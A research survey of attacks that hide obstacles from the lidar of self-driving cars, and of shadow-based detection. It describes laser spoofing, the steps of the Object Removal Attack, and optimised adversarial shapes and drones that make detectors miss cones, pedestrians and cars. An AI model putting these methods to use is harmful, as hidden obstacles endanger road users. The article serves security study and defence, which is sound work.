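# Hiding obstacles from the lidar of self-driving cars, and detecting them by their shadows in the point cloud

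## How lidar measures a scene and why objects leave shadows

Lidar (light detection and ranging) is a sensor that measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their reflections. In *Lidar for Autonomous Driving*, Li and Ibanez-Guzman (2020) wrote that most highly automated vehicles were using it despite its cost and moving parts, mainly because it measures distance much better than a camera. The car's software searches the measurements for vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians and plans a path around whatever it finds. If the software misses an obstacle, the car may hit it.

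Since 2015, security researchers have studied how an attacker could cause such errors. Some attacks make a car report an object that isn't there, while hiding attacks make it miss a real obstacle. One proposed defence uses the obstacle's shadow. A solid object blocks the laser, so the lidar gets no measurements from the region behind it, and this empty region is the shadow. An attacker who tampers with an obstacle's measurements may forget its shadow or be unable to change it, and the shadow is then evidence that something is there. The strength of that evidence depends on how the attacker hid the obstacle and on what else can leave a region empty.

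### Timing a pulse

A pulse travels to a surface and back, so the distance is half the travel time multiplied by the speed of light:

r = c·t / 2

Here r is the distance, c the speed of light and t the time between sending the pulse and receiving its reflection. (The full formula also divides by the refractive index of the medium, which is about 1 for air.) A reflection from 10 m away arrives after about 67 nanoseconds, and a timing error of one nanosecond shifts the result by 15 cm. Each recorded reflection is called a return. Because the direction of the pulse is known, a return gives a point in three dimensions, and the points from one sweep of the surroundings make up a point cloud. Each point also has an intensity value, which measures how much light came back.

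Not every pulse produces a return. Li and Ibanez-Guzman give the received power as approximately

P = E · (c·η·A / 2r²) · β · T

where E is the energy of the pulse, η the efficiency of the system, A the area of the receiving aperture, β the reflectance of the surface and T the loss in the air between. The term that matters most is r²: a surface at 100 m sends back a hundredth of the power that the same surface sends back from 10 m, and eye-safety rules prevent manufacturers from simply turning up the laser. The kind of surface matters as well. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) distinguishes diffuse reflection, in which a rough surface scatters light broadly so that some of it reaches the sensor, from specular reflection, in which a smooth surface acts like a mirror and usually sends the light somewhere else. When a pulse yields no measurement, according to Velodyne's *VLP-32C User Manual*, that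 sensor outputs a distance of 0. A pulse that goes off a mirror and a pulse fired at the sky can therefore leave the same blank.

The experiments on shadows mostly use spinning lidars. *You Can't See Me* (Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual design, in which a vertical stack of infrared lasers turns together with a matching stack of light detectors, and each laser and detector pair covers its own vertical angle. On a flat road, each downward-pointing laser traces a ring of points around the car. The best-known example is the Velodyne HDL-64E, which has 64 lasers, turns ten times a second, reaches 120 m and produces about 120,000 points per scan. In *Vision meets Robotics*, Geiger, Lenz and colleagues used it to record KITTI, a public set of driving scenes from Karlsruhe that much of the later work depends on.

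The rays fan out from the sensor, so points become sparser with distance. Neighbouring measurements of the HDL-64E are 0.09 degrees apart horizontally, which is 1.6 cm at 10 m and 8 cm at 50 m. The vertical gaps grow in the same proportion, so the number of points on an upright surface falls roughly with the square of the distance. Points on the road thin out faster, because the rays meet it at a shallower angle farther away. If the 64 lasers were spread evenly over the sensor's vertical view of 26.8 degrees, the rings on a flat road would be about 0.44 m apart at 10 m and nearly 4 m apart at 30 m. A shadow on the road appears only as gaps in these rings, so a distant shadow is hard to make out even when it is large.

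*GHySSeg* (2026) describes a shift in the car industry from spinning lidars to solid-state and hybrid solid-state designs, which have little or no rotating machinery. Shadows form the same way with these sensors, because they depend on where the rays go and not on how the sensor steers them, but the data may be messier. In *Ghosts in the Point Clouds*, Gump, Henley and colleagues (2026) study arrays in which many pixels share one lens. They show that light from a bright road sign can scatter inside the sensor and spill over to other pixels, creating false points and masking real ones. The HDL-64E largely avoided this by having only one detector active at a time in each of its two groups. Gump and colleagues point out that the widely used datasets contain little of this glare for that reason, so a shadow check that works on KITTI has not yet been tested against it.

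### One pulse, several returns

A laser beam widens as it travels, so part of a pulse can strike the edge of a parked car while the rest continues to the wall behind, and both surfaces reflect it. The lidar's return mode determines which of these reflections it reports. Velodyne sensors can report the strongest return, the last return, or both, but when set to report both, they record the two surfaces separately only if they are at least a metre apart. The strongest return is the default on all the spinning lidars that Cao and colleagues list. Rife and Li (2026), in *Characterizing Lidar Range-Measurement Ambiguity due to Multiple Returns*, say that cars generally use the strongest return because it makes the measurement more likely to come from one dominant surface.

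With a single-return setting, a lidar records at most one point per pulse. If it records something at 8 m along a ray, it records nothing at 12 m along the same ray. So if the lidar records an attacker's false return, that return replaces the true one. *Shadow-Catcher* (Hau, Demetriou and colleagues, 2021) therefore describes spoofing a point as moving an existing point to a new position.

The rule that a ray stops at the first surface also has exceptions. Rife and Li looked at what happens when a nearly motionless lidar measures along the same ray again and again. On a plain wall the readings varied by only 2 cm (one standard deviation). On a window, three of 30 returns apparently came from the glass, about 11.2 m away, and the others from the room behind it. Rays through thinly leaved trees jumped between surfaces as much as 2 m apart. So one should expect clean shadows behind car bodies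 and walls, and leaky ones behind windows and hedges. (Not behind every hedge: one in their data was dense enough to behave like a wall.)

### From points to objects

A point cloud lists the coordinates and intensity of each point, but not which points belong to a car. Software called a 3D object detector identifies the objects. It takes in the cloud and outputs bounding boxes, each with a label such as "car" or "pedestrian" and a confidence score. The system discards boxes with low scores.

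A simple way to find objects is to remove the ground points and cluster the rest, grouping points that lie close together. A common clustering algorithm, DBSCAN, starts a cluster at any point with enough neighbours within a set radius and extends it through those neighbours. It handles irregular shapes and works without the number of clusters being set in advance. Each cluster has a position and a size but no label. A sofa that has fallen off a truck forms a cluster just as a car does, if enough pulses hit it.

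Neural detectors instead learn from scenes in which people have drawn the boxes by hand, picking up which arrangements of points correspond to a car or a cyclist. Lang (2019) reported in *PointPillars* that a network trained on lidar points alone did better on KITTI than the best earlier methods, including ones that also used camera images, while processing 62 scans a second. According to Li and Ibanez-Guzman, the traditional methods need little computation and are easy to explain, but neural ones are far better at identifying what kind of object they have detected.

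A neural detector responds to patterns it has learned, so it can give an obstacle that fits none of them a low score and no box, even though the obstacle's points are all present in the cloud. Hau and colleagues cite earlier work which found that such detectors rely on a "critical point set", so that subtle changes to the input can greatly change the output. They also note that detectors learn only from the points on an object and ignore the empty space behind it. This limitation makes the shadow useful as a second check, because whatever fooled the network did not do so through the shadow.

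Detectors are usually tested on KITTI, whose 3D benchmark has 7,481 scenes for training and 7,518 for testing, recorded in daylight in and around one city. The benchmark decides whether a detector has found an object by measuring how much the detector's box overlaps the one drawn by a human. This overlap, called intersection over union (IoU), is the volume that the two boxes share divided by the volume that they cover together. For example, if two identical boxes are 4 m long and one sits 0.7 m too far forward, they share 3.3 m of length and together cover 4.7 m, so the overlap is about 70%. KITTI's *Object Detection Evaluation 2012*, which sets the rules for boxes in camera images, requires an overlap of 70% for cars and 50% for pedestrians and cyclists. KITTI's *Object Detection Evaluation* applies the same kind of measure to boxes in three dimensions. Precision is the share of reported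 boxes that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects that got a box. The usual summary score, average precision, combines the two.

A hiding attack lowers recall, but the benchmark counts some cars as missed even when the detector has roughly located them. At an overlap threshold of 70%, a box one metre too far forward counts as a miss, although a self-driving system that received this box would quite possibly brake anyway. Success rates for hiding attacks therefore depend on the overlap that the experimenters required, and they do not translate directly into collisions.

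### How long the shadow is

A lidar at height H scans a flat road on which there is an object of height h, lower than the lidar. The far edge of the object is a distance d from the lidar. The ray that just clears the top of this edge continues down and meets the road a distance l behind the object. The object blocks every ray aimed at the road between it and that point, so no light reaches this stretch, which is a shadow of length l.

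Two right-angled triangles share the grazing ray. The large one has the height of the lidar, H, and a base of d + l. The small one has the height of the object, h, and a base of l. They have the same angles, so their sides are in proportion:

h / l = H / (d + l)

and solving for l gives the formula that Hau and colleagues use:

l = d·h / (H − h)

The lidar on the KITTI car sits 1.73 m above the road, as Geiger and colleagues document. At that height, a box 0.5 m high whose far edge is 10 m away casts a shadow of 10 × 0.5 / (1.73 − 0.5), or about 4.1 m. A car 1.5 m high in the same place casts a shadow of about 65 m. The formula doesn't give a length for objects as tall as the lidar or taller, because the ray over the top runs level or upward and never reaches the road. The lidar therefore gets no ground returns within range behind a van or a 1.8 m adult.

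The shadow grows very quickly as h approaches H. At 10 m, a car 1.6 m high would cast a shadow of 123 m, nearly twice that of the car 10 cm lower, and it would extend beyond the sensor's range. So a small error in the height of a car's bounding box causes a large error in the predicted shadow length, while the same error for a low box has little effect. Lowering the lidar also lengthens the shadow. A sensor at headlight height, for example 0.6 m, would give the 0.5 m box a shadow of 50 m.

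A longer shadow can be harder to detect. At 30 m the low box casts a shadow of about 12 m, three times as long as at 10 m. But with evenly spaced lasers, the shadow at 10 m interrupts six or seven of the rings on the road, while the one at 30 m interrupts only about two, and gaps in so few rings are weak evidence of an obstacle.

The formula gives the shadow's length on flat ground. The shadow is shorter if the road climbs behind the object, because the grazing ray meets the road sooner, and longer if the road drops away. Its sides follow the leftmost and rightmost rays that touch the object, so it widens with distance. The shadow also has a height, which shrinks to zero at the far end when the object is lower than the lidar. A tall truck behind a small car rises above the grazing ray, so its upper part still reflects pulses, and on a map seen from above those points appear inside the car's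 shadow.

The calculation also starts from an object whose position and height are known, which suits checking boxes that the detector has already reported. A hidden obstacle has no box, so a check has to work backward from an empty stretch of road to the object that could have caused it. By the same triangles, a shadow that begins at distance d and has length l implies an object of height H·l / (d + l).

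### What optics guarantees

Hau and colleagues call the shadow a "physical invariant" because it follows from the way light behaves, regardless of a trained model's output. Light travels in straight lines, and an opaque object blocks it. An attacker can shape an object to confuse a neural network, but doing so cannot make the object transparent. Hau and colleagues found shadows behind 98% of the labelled objects in a sample of KITTI scenes.

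A solid obstacle on the road is guaranteed to leave a region without true returns behind it, but a region can also be empty for harmless reasons, such as a surface that reflects too little light back. The guarantee also applies only to the light itself, not to the data the software receives. An attacker who gets the lidar to accept false pulses can add points to the point cloud where no real pulse reached, so that the shadow in the data no longer matches the shadow on the road.

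An attacker who wants to hide an obstacle can leave its lidar returns alone, move them or erase them. In the first case, the attacker gets the detector to misjudge the returns, for instance by using an object with an unusual shape. The shadow should then stay intact, behind a group of points that the detector has drawn no box around. To move the returns, the attacker sends false laser pulses (spoofing) so that the lidar records points elsewhere along the same rays. This should empty the place where the obstacle stands, and any points that end up farther away fall into its shadow and partly fill it. Erasing the returns, which Cao and colleagues call a physical removal attack, should leave one continuous void from the front of the obstacle to the end of its shadow, without the object's points that would normally appear at the near end.

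## 2015 to 2021: false laser returns, first to add objects and then to hide them

The technique of hiding an obstacle by moving its lidar returns grew out of attacks that added false objects. In 2015, Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues made a car lidar record walls that did not exist, as they reported in *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors*. Their sensor, an ibeo LUX 3 with four scanning layers and a range of up to 200 m, stood in a laboratory one metre from a real wall. During the attack, it also recorded copies of that wall about 40, 50 and 70 m away.

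This kind of spoofing works because the lidar cannot distinguish its own pulses from others. The LUX 3's pulses carried no identifying code. After each pulse, the sensor detects reflections for the time light takes to travel to its maximum range and back, which is 1.33 microseconds for 200 m. An attacker who picks up the pulse can send back an imitation within that time. The lidar treats the imitation as a reflection and converts its arrival time into a distance, so the longer the attacker waits, the farther away the false point appears. The lidar places each point in the direction the sensor is facing at that moment, so the false points appear roughly in the direction of the attacker.

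Petit and colleagues could not place a false object closer than 20 m. They blamed a 64-nanosecond delay in their equipment, although by the formula r = c·t/2 this delay corresponds to only about 10 m. They listed this minimum distance as a limitation because a slow car would have enough time to react to a wall 40 m away.

The real wall also stayed in the data. The LUX 3 can record up to three returns per pulse, so the false walls appeared as second and third returns, behind the true first one. Petit and colleagues raised hiding real objects only as a possibility. The sensor's tracking software could follow at most 65 objects, so an attacker who flooded it with false ones might leave no room for real ones.

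In *Illusion and Dazzle*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2017) attacked a Velodyne VLP-16, a spinning lidar with 16 lasers. They produced at most ten false points at once, in a strip about 2 degrees wide. They pointed out that at 55 m such a strip is 1.9 m wide, about the width of a car, and that 55 m is also the braking distance from 60 mph. A car at that speed that detects the points 55 m ahead therefore has no time to check whether they are real.

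The strip was narrow because a spinning lidar receives light only from roughly the direction it is facing. Shin and colleagues calculated that the VLP-16 needed a receiving angle of only 0.0048 degrees to catch its own reflections, but its actual angle was about 2 degrees. A smaller angle would have reduced the number of false points an attacker could add, but it would also have made the sensor less sensitive.

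They also overcame the distance limit, making false points appear between the lidar and an attacking device 12 m away. For this, the false return had to reach the lidar before a pulse could have travelled to the attacker and back. The VLP-16 fires on a regular schedule, so an attacker can predict the next pulse and send the false return early enough.

The same paper describes a crude hiding attack. A strong enough light blinded the sensor in one sector, so a metal plate in front of the lidar disappeared from the data. The attacker can't target individual points this way. Shin and colleagues thought a vehicle could easily detect the interference, though they found no function in the lidar that raised an alarm.

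### From ten points to two hundred

Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, next tried to create false points that a self-driving system would take for an obstacle. They improved on Shin's equipment and covered all 16 vertical angles of a VLP-16 over 8 degrees horizontally. About 100 false points appeared, but only about 60 of them, near the centre of the beam, did so reliably, which is why later papers give the number as either 60 or 100. The paper's attack calculations use 60 as the upper limit.

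Cao and colleagues recorded false points indoors, merged them with scans of real roads, and ran the result through Apollo, Baidu's open-source self-driving system. They replayed Shin's recordings and their own, tried 100 directions around the car, and then tried 100 random shapes, each with 160 points, more than they could physically produce. Apollo reported no obstacle in any trial. A real car 7 m ahead covers a much wider angle and returns far more points than these false objects.

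So the researchers searched for arrangements of false points that Apollo's network would detect as an obstacle. The network divides a map of the road into cells and estimates, for each cell, whether it belongs to an obstacle, with a confidence score for the detection. To raise both values at the chosen spot, the search rotated the recorded false points around the lidar, moved them nearer or farther and stretched their height. An ordinary optimiser kept getting stuck in poor solutions. Starting it from many different positions raised the average success rate across attacks with 20, 40 and 60 points from 18.9% to 43.3%. With 60 points, the rate reached about 75%. In one successful case, 20 false points produced a detected obstacle of 283 points, because Apollo had grouped them with ordinary returns from the road.

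The evidence for the 75% is fairly narrow. Cao and colleagues used 300 scans from 30 seconds of driving and assumed that the attacker knew the inner workings of the software. Sun, Cao and colleagues later made 20 such ghosts that fooled a later version of Apollo, but none of them fooled either of two other detectors, PointPillars and PointRCNN (*Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, 2020).

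Sun and colleagues found a more general weakness. A real car 5 to 8 m ahead should return about 2,000 points, so it's strange that 60 can pass for one. Their explanation is that a car behind another car often returns only a few points, and detectors learn from such examples that a few points can be a car. The detectors do not learn that this makes sense only when something stands in front. Sun and colleagues therefore copied the patterns of partly hidden cars and moved them to a spot directly ahead of the vehicle, where nothing blocked the view. With 60 points this worked about 80% of the time on three different types of detector, without any knowledge of how those detectors worked inside. (They also proposed a defence, CARLO, which rejects reported cars whose points would be physically impossible.)

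They had also improved the equipment and could now reliably place up to 200 points within a horizontal angle of 10 degrees. Later simulations used this limit, although it had been measured on only one model of lidar, the VLP-16.

### Why a missed obstacle is usually worse

In Baidu's simulator, Cao and colleagues' ghost made a car travelling at 43 km/h stop within a second. The simulator did not model the physics of the vehicle, and an ordinary car can't normally brake that hard, but even a milder emergency stop can injure passengers or cause a rear-end collision. In another simulation, a car waiting at a red light stayed there after the light turned green because the ghost was still in front of it.

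In both cases, however, the car errs on the side of stopping. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian keeps driving. For this reason Hau, Co and colleagues (2021), in *Object Removal Attacks on LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors*, considered hiding attacks more dangerous than ghosts, and *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026) ranks them the same way. The comparison depends on the situation, since a ghost on a fast road could easily be worse than an undetected bollard in a car park. A hiding attack also has to last until the car can no longer stop in time, whereas a ghost has to last only until the car brakes.

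### Moving an obstacle's points

Hau, Co and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *Shadow-Catcher*, presented the Object Removal Attack in February 2021. It uses the same false pulses as the ghost attacks, but to hide real objects. If the lidar keeps only one return per ray, a false return replaces the true one, so an attacker can move a pedestrian's points to somewhere behind the pedestrian. Doing this on enough rays leaves the detector with too few points to recognise the pedestrian.

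Whether the true point disappears depends on the lidar's return mode. Hau and colleagues assumed the usual setting, in which the lidar keeps the strongest return, so the false pulse must be stronger than the pedestrian's reflection. If the lidar keeps the last return instead, a false pulse from behind the pedestrian should replace the true point because it arrives later. A lidar that records two returns can keep both points, and then the attack adds false points without removing the pedestrian. This is also why the false walls of 2015 did not hide the real wall.

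The attacker only needs to make points appear farther away than they are, which is easier than making them appear closer. This doesn't require Shin and colleagues' method for creating false points in front of the attacker.

Hau and colleagues tested the simplest version of the idea, which they called ORA-Random:

1. The attacker finds the target object and works out which of the car's lidar points fall on it. This means converting the object's position into the coordinates of the car's lidar.
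2. Of these points, the attacker keeps as candidates only those within the horizontal angle that the spoofing can reach, measured from the left edge of the object's bounding box.
3. The attacker picks candidates at random, up to the point budget.
4. Each chosen point moves away from the lidar by a random distance, along its own ray. All the others stay where they are.

The fourth step is a simple scaling. If the lidar is at the origin and a point p is at distance r, moving it back by Δ gives

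p′ = p · (r + Δ) / r

For example, a point 10 m away and 1 m to the left of the car's centre line moves back by 5 m. All its coordinates grow by half, so it ends up 15 m away and 1.5 m to the left, still in the same direction from the lidar. The scan contains as many points as before, but fewer of them are on the obstacle. The moved points end up behind it, largely in its shadow. Researchers first used that shadow in 2022 to look for obstacles that a detector had missed.

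Hau and colleagues assumed Sun's limits of 200 points and 10 degrees. At a distance of 7 m, 10 degrees covers only 1.2 m, which is less than the width of a car, so the attack could not reach some of a nearby car's points even without the 200-point limit. At 20 m the same angle covers 3.5 m.

### What happened to the detectors

The experiment used the 3,769 scenes of KITTI that researchers usually set aside for validation, and two detectors that work on lidar data alone. PointRCNN computes features directly from sets of points, while Point-GNN first links the points into a graph. Hau and colleagues moved between 10 and 200 points on cars, pedestrians and cyclists and ran the altered scans through both detectors. These are some of the resulting average precisions, in percent, for objects that KITTI classes as moderately difficult:

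| Detector | Object | No attack | 10 points | 60 points | 200 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointRCNN | Car | 78.6 | 65.1 | 48.0 | 31.1 |
| PointRCNN | Pedestrian | 54.9 | 43.0 | 32.0 | 19.0 |
| PointRCNN | Cyclist | 56.3 | 39.0 | 19.1 | 9.4 |
| Point-GNN | Car | 88.8 | 78.3 | 53.7 | 28.0 |
| Point-GNN | Pedestrian | 70.3 | 70.3 | 48.1 | 26.6 |
| Point-GNN | Cyclist | 64.4 | 64.2 | 27.0 | 3.7 |

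Recall is a better measure than average precision of how many objects the attack hid, because average precision also falls when a detector reports false objects, which the scattered points might cause. With 200 points, recall for pedestrians and cyclists fell below 25% on both detectors.

Hau and colleagues concluded that the attack affected the detection of cyclists most, followed by pedestrians and then cars. They attribute this mainly to smaller objects having fewer points, so that removing a fixed number takes away a larger share. By a rough calculation using the ray spacing of KITTI's lidar, and assuming its lasers are spread evenly, a flat panel the size of a pedestrian (0.6 m wide and 1.7 m high) would return about 880 points at 10 m, 220 at 20 m and 100 at 30 m. An attacker able to remove 200 points could therefore remove less than a quarter of the panel's points at 10 m, nearly all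 of them at 20 m, and all of them at 30 m. Cyclists are also less common in the dataset, which may leave the detectors worse at recognising them.

The table supports this ranking for cyclists, whose average precision falls by 83% of its original value on PointRCNN and 94% on Point-GNN. The order of cars and pedestrians is less clear. Pedestrians lose slightly more than cars on PointRCNN (65% against 61%), but less on Point-GNN (62% against 68%). One likely reason is that KITTI requires boxes for cars to overlap more closely with the true ones, so a box can fail after a few moved points shift or stretch it. Some of the cars counted as hidden were therefore probably detected, but with inaccurate boxes. The stricter requirement would also explain why moving 10 points lowers Point-GNN's average precision by ten percentage points on cars and hardly at all on pedestrians.

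### Near objects resist

Objects close to the car were harder to hide. Hau and colleagues saw some effect within 11 m, but wrote that the random attack did not drastically reduce recall there. Beyond that distance, it became highly effective against pedestrians and cyclists. Results followed the same pattern across KITTI's difficulty classes, which depend on an object's size in the image and how much of it is blocked from view. Moving 60 lidar points lowered PointRCNN's average precision by 16 percentage points on easy cars, 31 on moderate ones and 37 on hard ones.

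An attack limited to 200 points can remove at most a tenth of the roughly 2,000 points on a car 7 m away. The remaining 1,800 still outline the car, and they are probably far more than a detector needs, since Sun's ghosts could pass for a nearby car with only 60 well-arranged points. Accepting so few points as a car makes detectors easy to fool with ghosts, but it may also protect them against this kind of hiding.

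*LiDAttack* (2024) tested a different attack, which used a specially shaped object placed next to the target. In physical tests, this attack's success rate also fell as the target came closer, and the paper gives the same reason, that a closer target returns more points.

The attack can still do harm even though it fails at short range, because a car has to detect an obstacle well before reaching it. By Shin's figure, braking from 60 mph takes 55 m, so a car that brakes the instant it detects an obstacle can stop within 11 m only if it is travelling at about 27 mph (43 km/h) or less. At any higher speed, a pedestrian who stays hidden until the car is 11 m away is in serious danger.

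Random selection is also a weak strategy, because it thins the object out more or less evenly, while some points probably matter much more to the detector than others. Hau and colleagues suggested choosing points with an optimisation algorithm, and cite earlier digital work in which changing at most 150 points defeated detectors 95% of the time. The ORA-Random results therefore probably underestimate what an attacker with full control over 200 points could do.

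### What a digital test leaves open

Nobody had shown that an attacker could have such control. Hau and colleagues changed the coordinates in recorded scans instead of sending pulses at a lidar, and left physical tests to future work. In their simulation, every false return replaced the true one, but on a real sensor some false pulses might be too weak to do so.

The random selection may be difficult to carry out, because it assumes that the attacker can pick any of the object's points, on any of the lidar's rings. Cao and colleagues had found in 2019 that false points were hard to place precisely. They also noted that a lidar with 64 lasers runs through its vertical angles in about the same time as one with 16, so an attacker who can only just keep up with the 16-laser sensor can't hit more vertical angles on the 64-laser one. KITTI's scans come from a 64-laser lidar, but the budget of 200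 points came from a 16-laser one. An attacker limited to some of the rings would leave the object's points on the other rings untouched, and the experiment did not test how detectors respond to that.

The attacker also has to know where the object's points lie from the car's point of view, keep a beam on a moving lidar, and update the attack with every scan, which at ten scans per second means 30 times during a three-second approach. Hau and colleagues scored each scan separately, but a self-driving system usually tracks objects over time and may keep tracking a pedestrian who is missing from a few scans. They planned to study the effect on driving decisions later in a simulator.

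*Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of physical attacks on lidar, describes later research that criticised the earlier spoofing studies for relying on a single lidar, the VLP-16, and for assuming capabilities that nobody had validated. In 2022 Cao and colleagues still described the Object Removal Attack as a simulation, and in their own experiments on a real VLP-16 they chose to erase an obstacle's returns instead of moving them.

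## 2019 to 2021: physical objects shaped so that detectors miss them

To move an obstacle's returns, an attacker has to hit a moving lidar with false pulses at the right moment, scan after scan. From 2019, researchers studied a way of hiding obstacles without a laser. The attacker changes the shape of an object, or puts something near it, and lets the lidar measure the scene normally. Every point in the scan is a true return from a real surface, but the 3D object detector fails to recognise the object.

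In *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019) searched for changes to the surface of a cube that would make Apollo fail to detect it. They represented the surface as a mesh of flat triangles and used an optimiser to move the triangles' corners.

### Adjusting a shape against a simulated lidar

The search goes through too many shapes to print and scan each one, so Cao and colleagues simulated the lidar. They cast rays in the directions of the points in a real road scan. Their program calculates where each ray first meets the mesh. If the ray meets the mesh before it reaches the recorded background point, the program replaces that point with one on the mesh.

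With the lidar at the origin, a ray in direction r (a vector of length 1) meets the plane of a triangle at distance

t = (n · v) / (n · r)

where v is one corner of the triangle and n is the direction perpendicular to it. The simulated point is at t·r. As the triangle moves, t changes smoothly. For example, pushing a triangle back by 2 cm along n moves the point by 2 cm if the triangle faces the lidar squarely, and by 4 cm if it is tilted by 60 degrees. The program can therefore calculate how a small movement of each corner affects the points, how the points affect the detector's output, and so which way to move the corner to lower the detector's confidence.

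Apollo's preprocessing breaks this chain. It passes on only summary values for each cell of its road map, such as the number of points and their average height. The count changes only when a point crosses into another cell, so a small movement usually gives the optimiser no information. Cao and colleagues replaced the count with a smooth approximation that lets a point belong partly to several cells. A simple version is inaccurate. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a point inside a cell counts as only 0.504 of a point. A steeper function brings the value close to 1.

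The optimiser minimises a quantity called the loss, which has two parts:

L = L_adv + λ·L_r

In the 2019 work, L_adv is Apollo's confidence that there is an obstacle in the cells the object occupies. L_r grows when corners move far or when neighbouring corners move differently, so minimising it keeps the surface smooth enough to print. λ sets the balance between the two. Because the car's position relative to the object changes, the optimiser can also average the loss over many positions and angles. Objects made this way evaded Apollo at 91 to 96% of positions the optimiser had not used.

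This method requires access to the internals of the detector's network. An attacker who can see only the network's outputs can use an evolutionary search, which makes random variants of a shape, keeps those with the lowest loss and repeats. Over 45 combinations of position and angle, the first method hid a 50 cm cube 71% of the time and the evolutionary search hid it 62% of the time. For a 75 cm cube, which reflects more pulses, the rates were 51% and 36%.

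Inside knowledge of the detector made a much larger difference in the 2021 work. The researchers used it to reshape a one-metre traffic cone, moving each corner by about 3 cm on average, and hid the cone in all 100 test scenes. An evolutionary search that lacked this knowledge succeeded in 9 scenes, and random dents of similar size succeeded in 8. A worn or dented cone is therefore unlikely to go undetected by accident, at least with this detector.

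The cone also had to fool a camera, because self-driving systems usually combine the two sensors. The 2021 team simulated both views of the same mesh and minimised the sum of the two networks' confidence scores. They counted a success only if both networks missed the object. They tested four pairs of lidar and camera networks on KITTI scenes in which the unmodified object was always detectable. Both networks missed the cone and the bench, each tested on two pairs, in every scene. They missed a child's toy car, tested on all four pairs, in 91% to 97% of scenes. Shapes made for one pair worked on another about 75% of the time, but some pairs share a network, so this is weaker evidence that the shapes would work on unfamiliar systems.

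### Hiding a car with something near it

In *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020) shaped an object that hides a car from lidar detectors when placed on its roof, since an attacker can't easily reshape the whole car. They looked for one shape that would work on any small vehicle in any scene, so the attacker wouldn't need to scan the location in advance.

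A detector first proposes many overlapping boxes for a car and then keeps the best. If the attacker suppresses only the best box, another takes its place. Tu and colleagues therefore used a loss that covers all of them:

L_adv = −Σ IoU(y*, y) · log(1 − s)

Here y* is the true box, y a proposed box and s its confidence score. The sum includes every proposed box whose score and overlap with the true box both exceed 0.1. A perfectly placed box with a score of 0.9 adds 2.3 to the loss, while one with a score of 0.1 adds 0.1, so confident, well-placed boxes influence the optimisation most. As in the 2019 work, a second term keeps the surface smooth.

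The paper's main result is a success rate of 80%, measured in simulation on KITTI cars with at least ten lidar points, using a shape optimised for the detector it attacked. That detector was a version of PIXOR, which views the point cloud from above as a grid of cells. The rate was 80.9% for the version that uses the density of points in each cell and 77.3% for the standard one, which records only whether a cell is occupied. It was 57.5% for PointPillars and 32.3% for PointRCNN. The attack on standard PIXOR used an evolutionary search that needed only the detector's outputs. On the density version, where both methods were possible, this search did about as well as an attack that used knowledge of the detector's internals.

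Tu and colleagues suggest that PointRCNN resists the attack because it proposes a box from every point, so a nearby car generates too many proposals to suppress. The attack on PointRCNN almost never worked on cars close to the lidar. The Object Removal Attack also worked poorly at close range, but shaped objects don't always fail there. Against the density version of PIXOR, they worked best on the nearest cars.

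The shapes carried over to other detectors unevenly, so an attack could fail if the attacker didn't know which detector a car used. Shapes made for standard PIXOR hid only 8.2% of cars from PointPillars, while those made for PointPillars hid 54.9% from PIXOR.

Ordinary cargo can cause the same error. With an unmodified couch on the roof, PIXOR missed 23.3% of the cars it otherwise detected, and with a canoe it missed 26.9%. Moving the vertices of the couch's mesh by at most 3 cm raised the miss rate from 23.3% to 68.6%.

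Tu and colleagues used KITTI's 70% overlap threshold, so some cars they counted as hidden may have been detected with a slightly misplaced box. In *Can We Use Arbitrary Objects to Attack LiDAR Perception in Autonomous Driving?* (2021), Zhu, Miao and colleagues used a stricter test, counting any sufficiently confident box that overlapped the car by more than 10% as a detection. They report a 77% success rate for the rooftop attack in their own comparison, which suggests that the lenient definition did not inflate Tu's result much.

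Their own attack looks for a few positions around a car where small reflecting objects of any shape would make the detector miss the car. It tries to minimise the highest confidence score among the boxes near the car, and succeeds when that score falls below the detector's threshold. The search tries many random sets of positions, measures how much each position contributes by removing it, and keeps the smallest set that still works. The attacker needs a similar lidar to record the scene and must be able to query the detector, but doesn't need to know how the detector works internally.

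This hid the car from PIXOR in 93% of 200 KITTI scenes. It took about five positions on average, though more than half of the successful cases needed at most two. On three other detectors, each tested on 100 scenes, the success rate was between 71% and 89%. Zhu and colleagues explain that a distant or partly hidden car has few points, so a few extra points near its edges can distort its apparent outline.

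Zhu's attack is also less sensitive to placement errors than Tu's. Shifting Tu's rooftop object by 15 cm cut its success rate from 77% to 43%, while shifting the objects in Zhu's attack by the same distance lowered the rate only from 82% to 78%. However, Zhu's positions are specific to a street and may not work on another.

### What happened with real sensors

Tu and colleagues tested only in simulation. The other three groups also made recordings with real lidars:

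| Test | Detector | Without the attack | With the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues, 2019: printed object on a road | Apollo 2.0 | Plain box detected in 12 of 18 scans | Detected in 0 of 36 |
| Cao and colleagues, 2021: printed 75 cm cube on a road | Lidar network of Apollo 2.5 | Plain cube detected in 84 of 99 scans | Detected in 1 of 108 |
| Cao and colleagues, 2021: miniature cone | Lidar and camera networks of Apollo 5.5 | Plain cone detected at 19 of 20 positions | Detected at 2 of 20 |
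| Zhu and colleagues, 2021: two drones near a car | PIXOR | Car detected in both test scenes | Car missed in 88.5% of scans |

The comparisons with plain objects matter because Apollo 2.0 missed even the ordinary box in a third of the scans. The 2021 cube is stronger evidence because the network usually detected the plain version. But the scans come from a few drives past one object in one place, and successive scans are so similar that 108 of them amount to far fewer than 108 independent trials.

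Nobody has shown the two-sensor attack at full size on a road. The 2021 team lost access to their test vehicle and continued in the laboratory, using a cone less than a sixth of its real size on a printed model road. At full scale, the cone would have been only 3 to 3.5 m from the sensors. They tested the effect on driving in a simulator, where Apollo hit the modified cone at 30 km/h in all 100 runs and stopped for the normal cone in all 100.

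The drone test covers a more useful range of distances. A car with a lidar on its roof approached the target from 30 m to 5 m at about 2 m/s, recording 801 scans. Each drone added only three to five points. The detector missed the target in nearly all scans beyond 20 m and in about 80% of those between 5 and 10 m. In real traffic, a car would approach faster and have fewer scans to detect the target, but the drones would have to hold their positions around a moving target.

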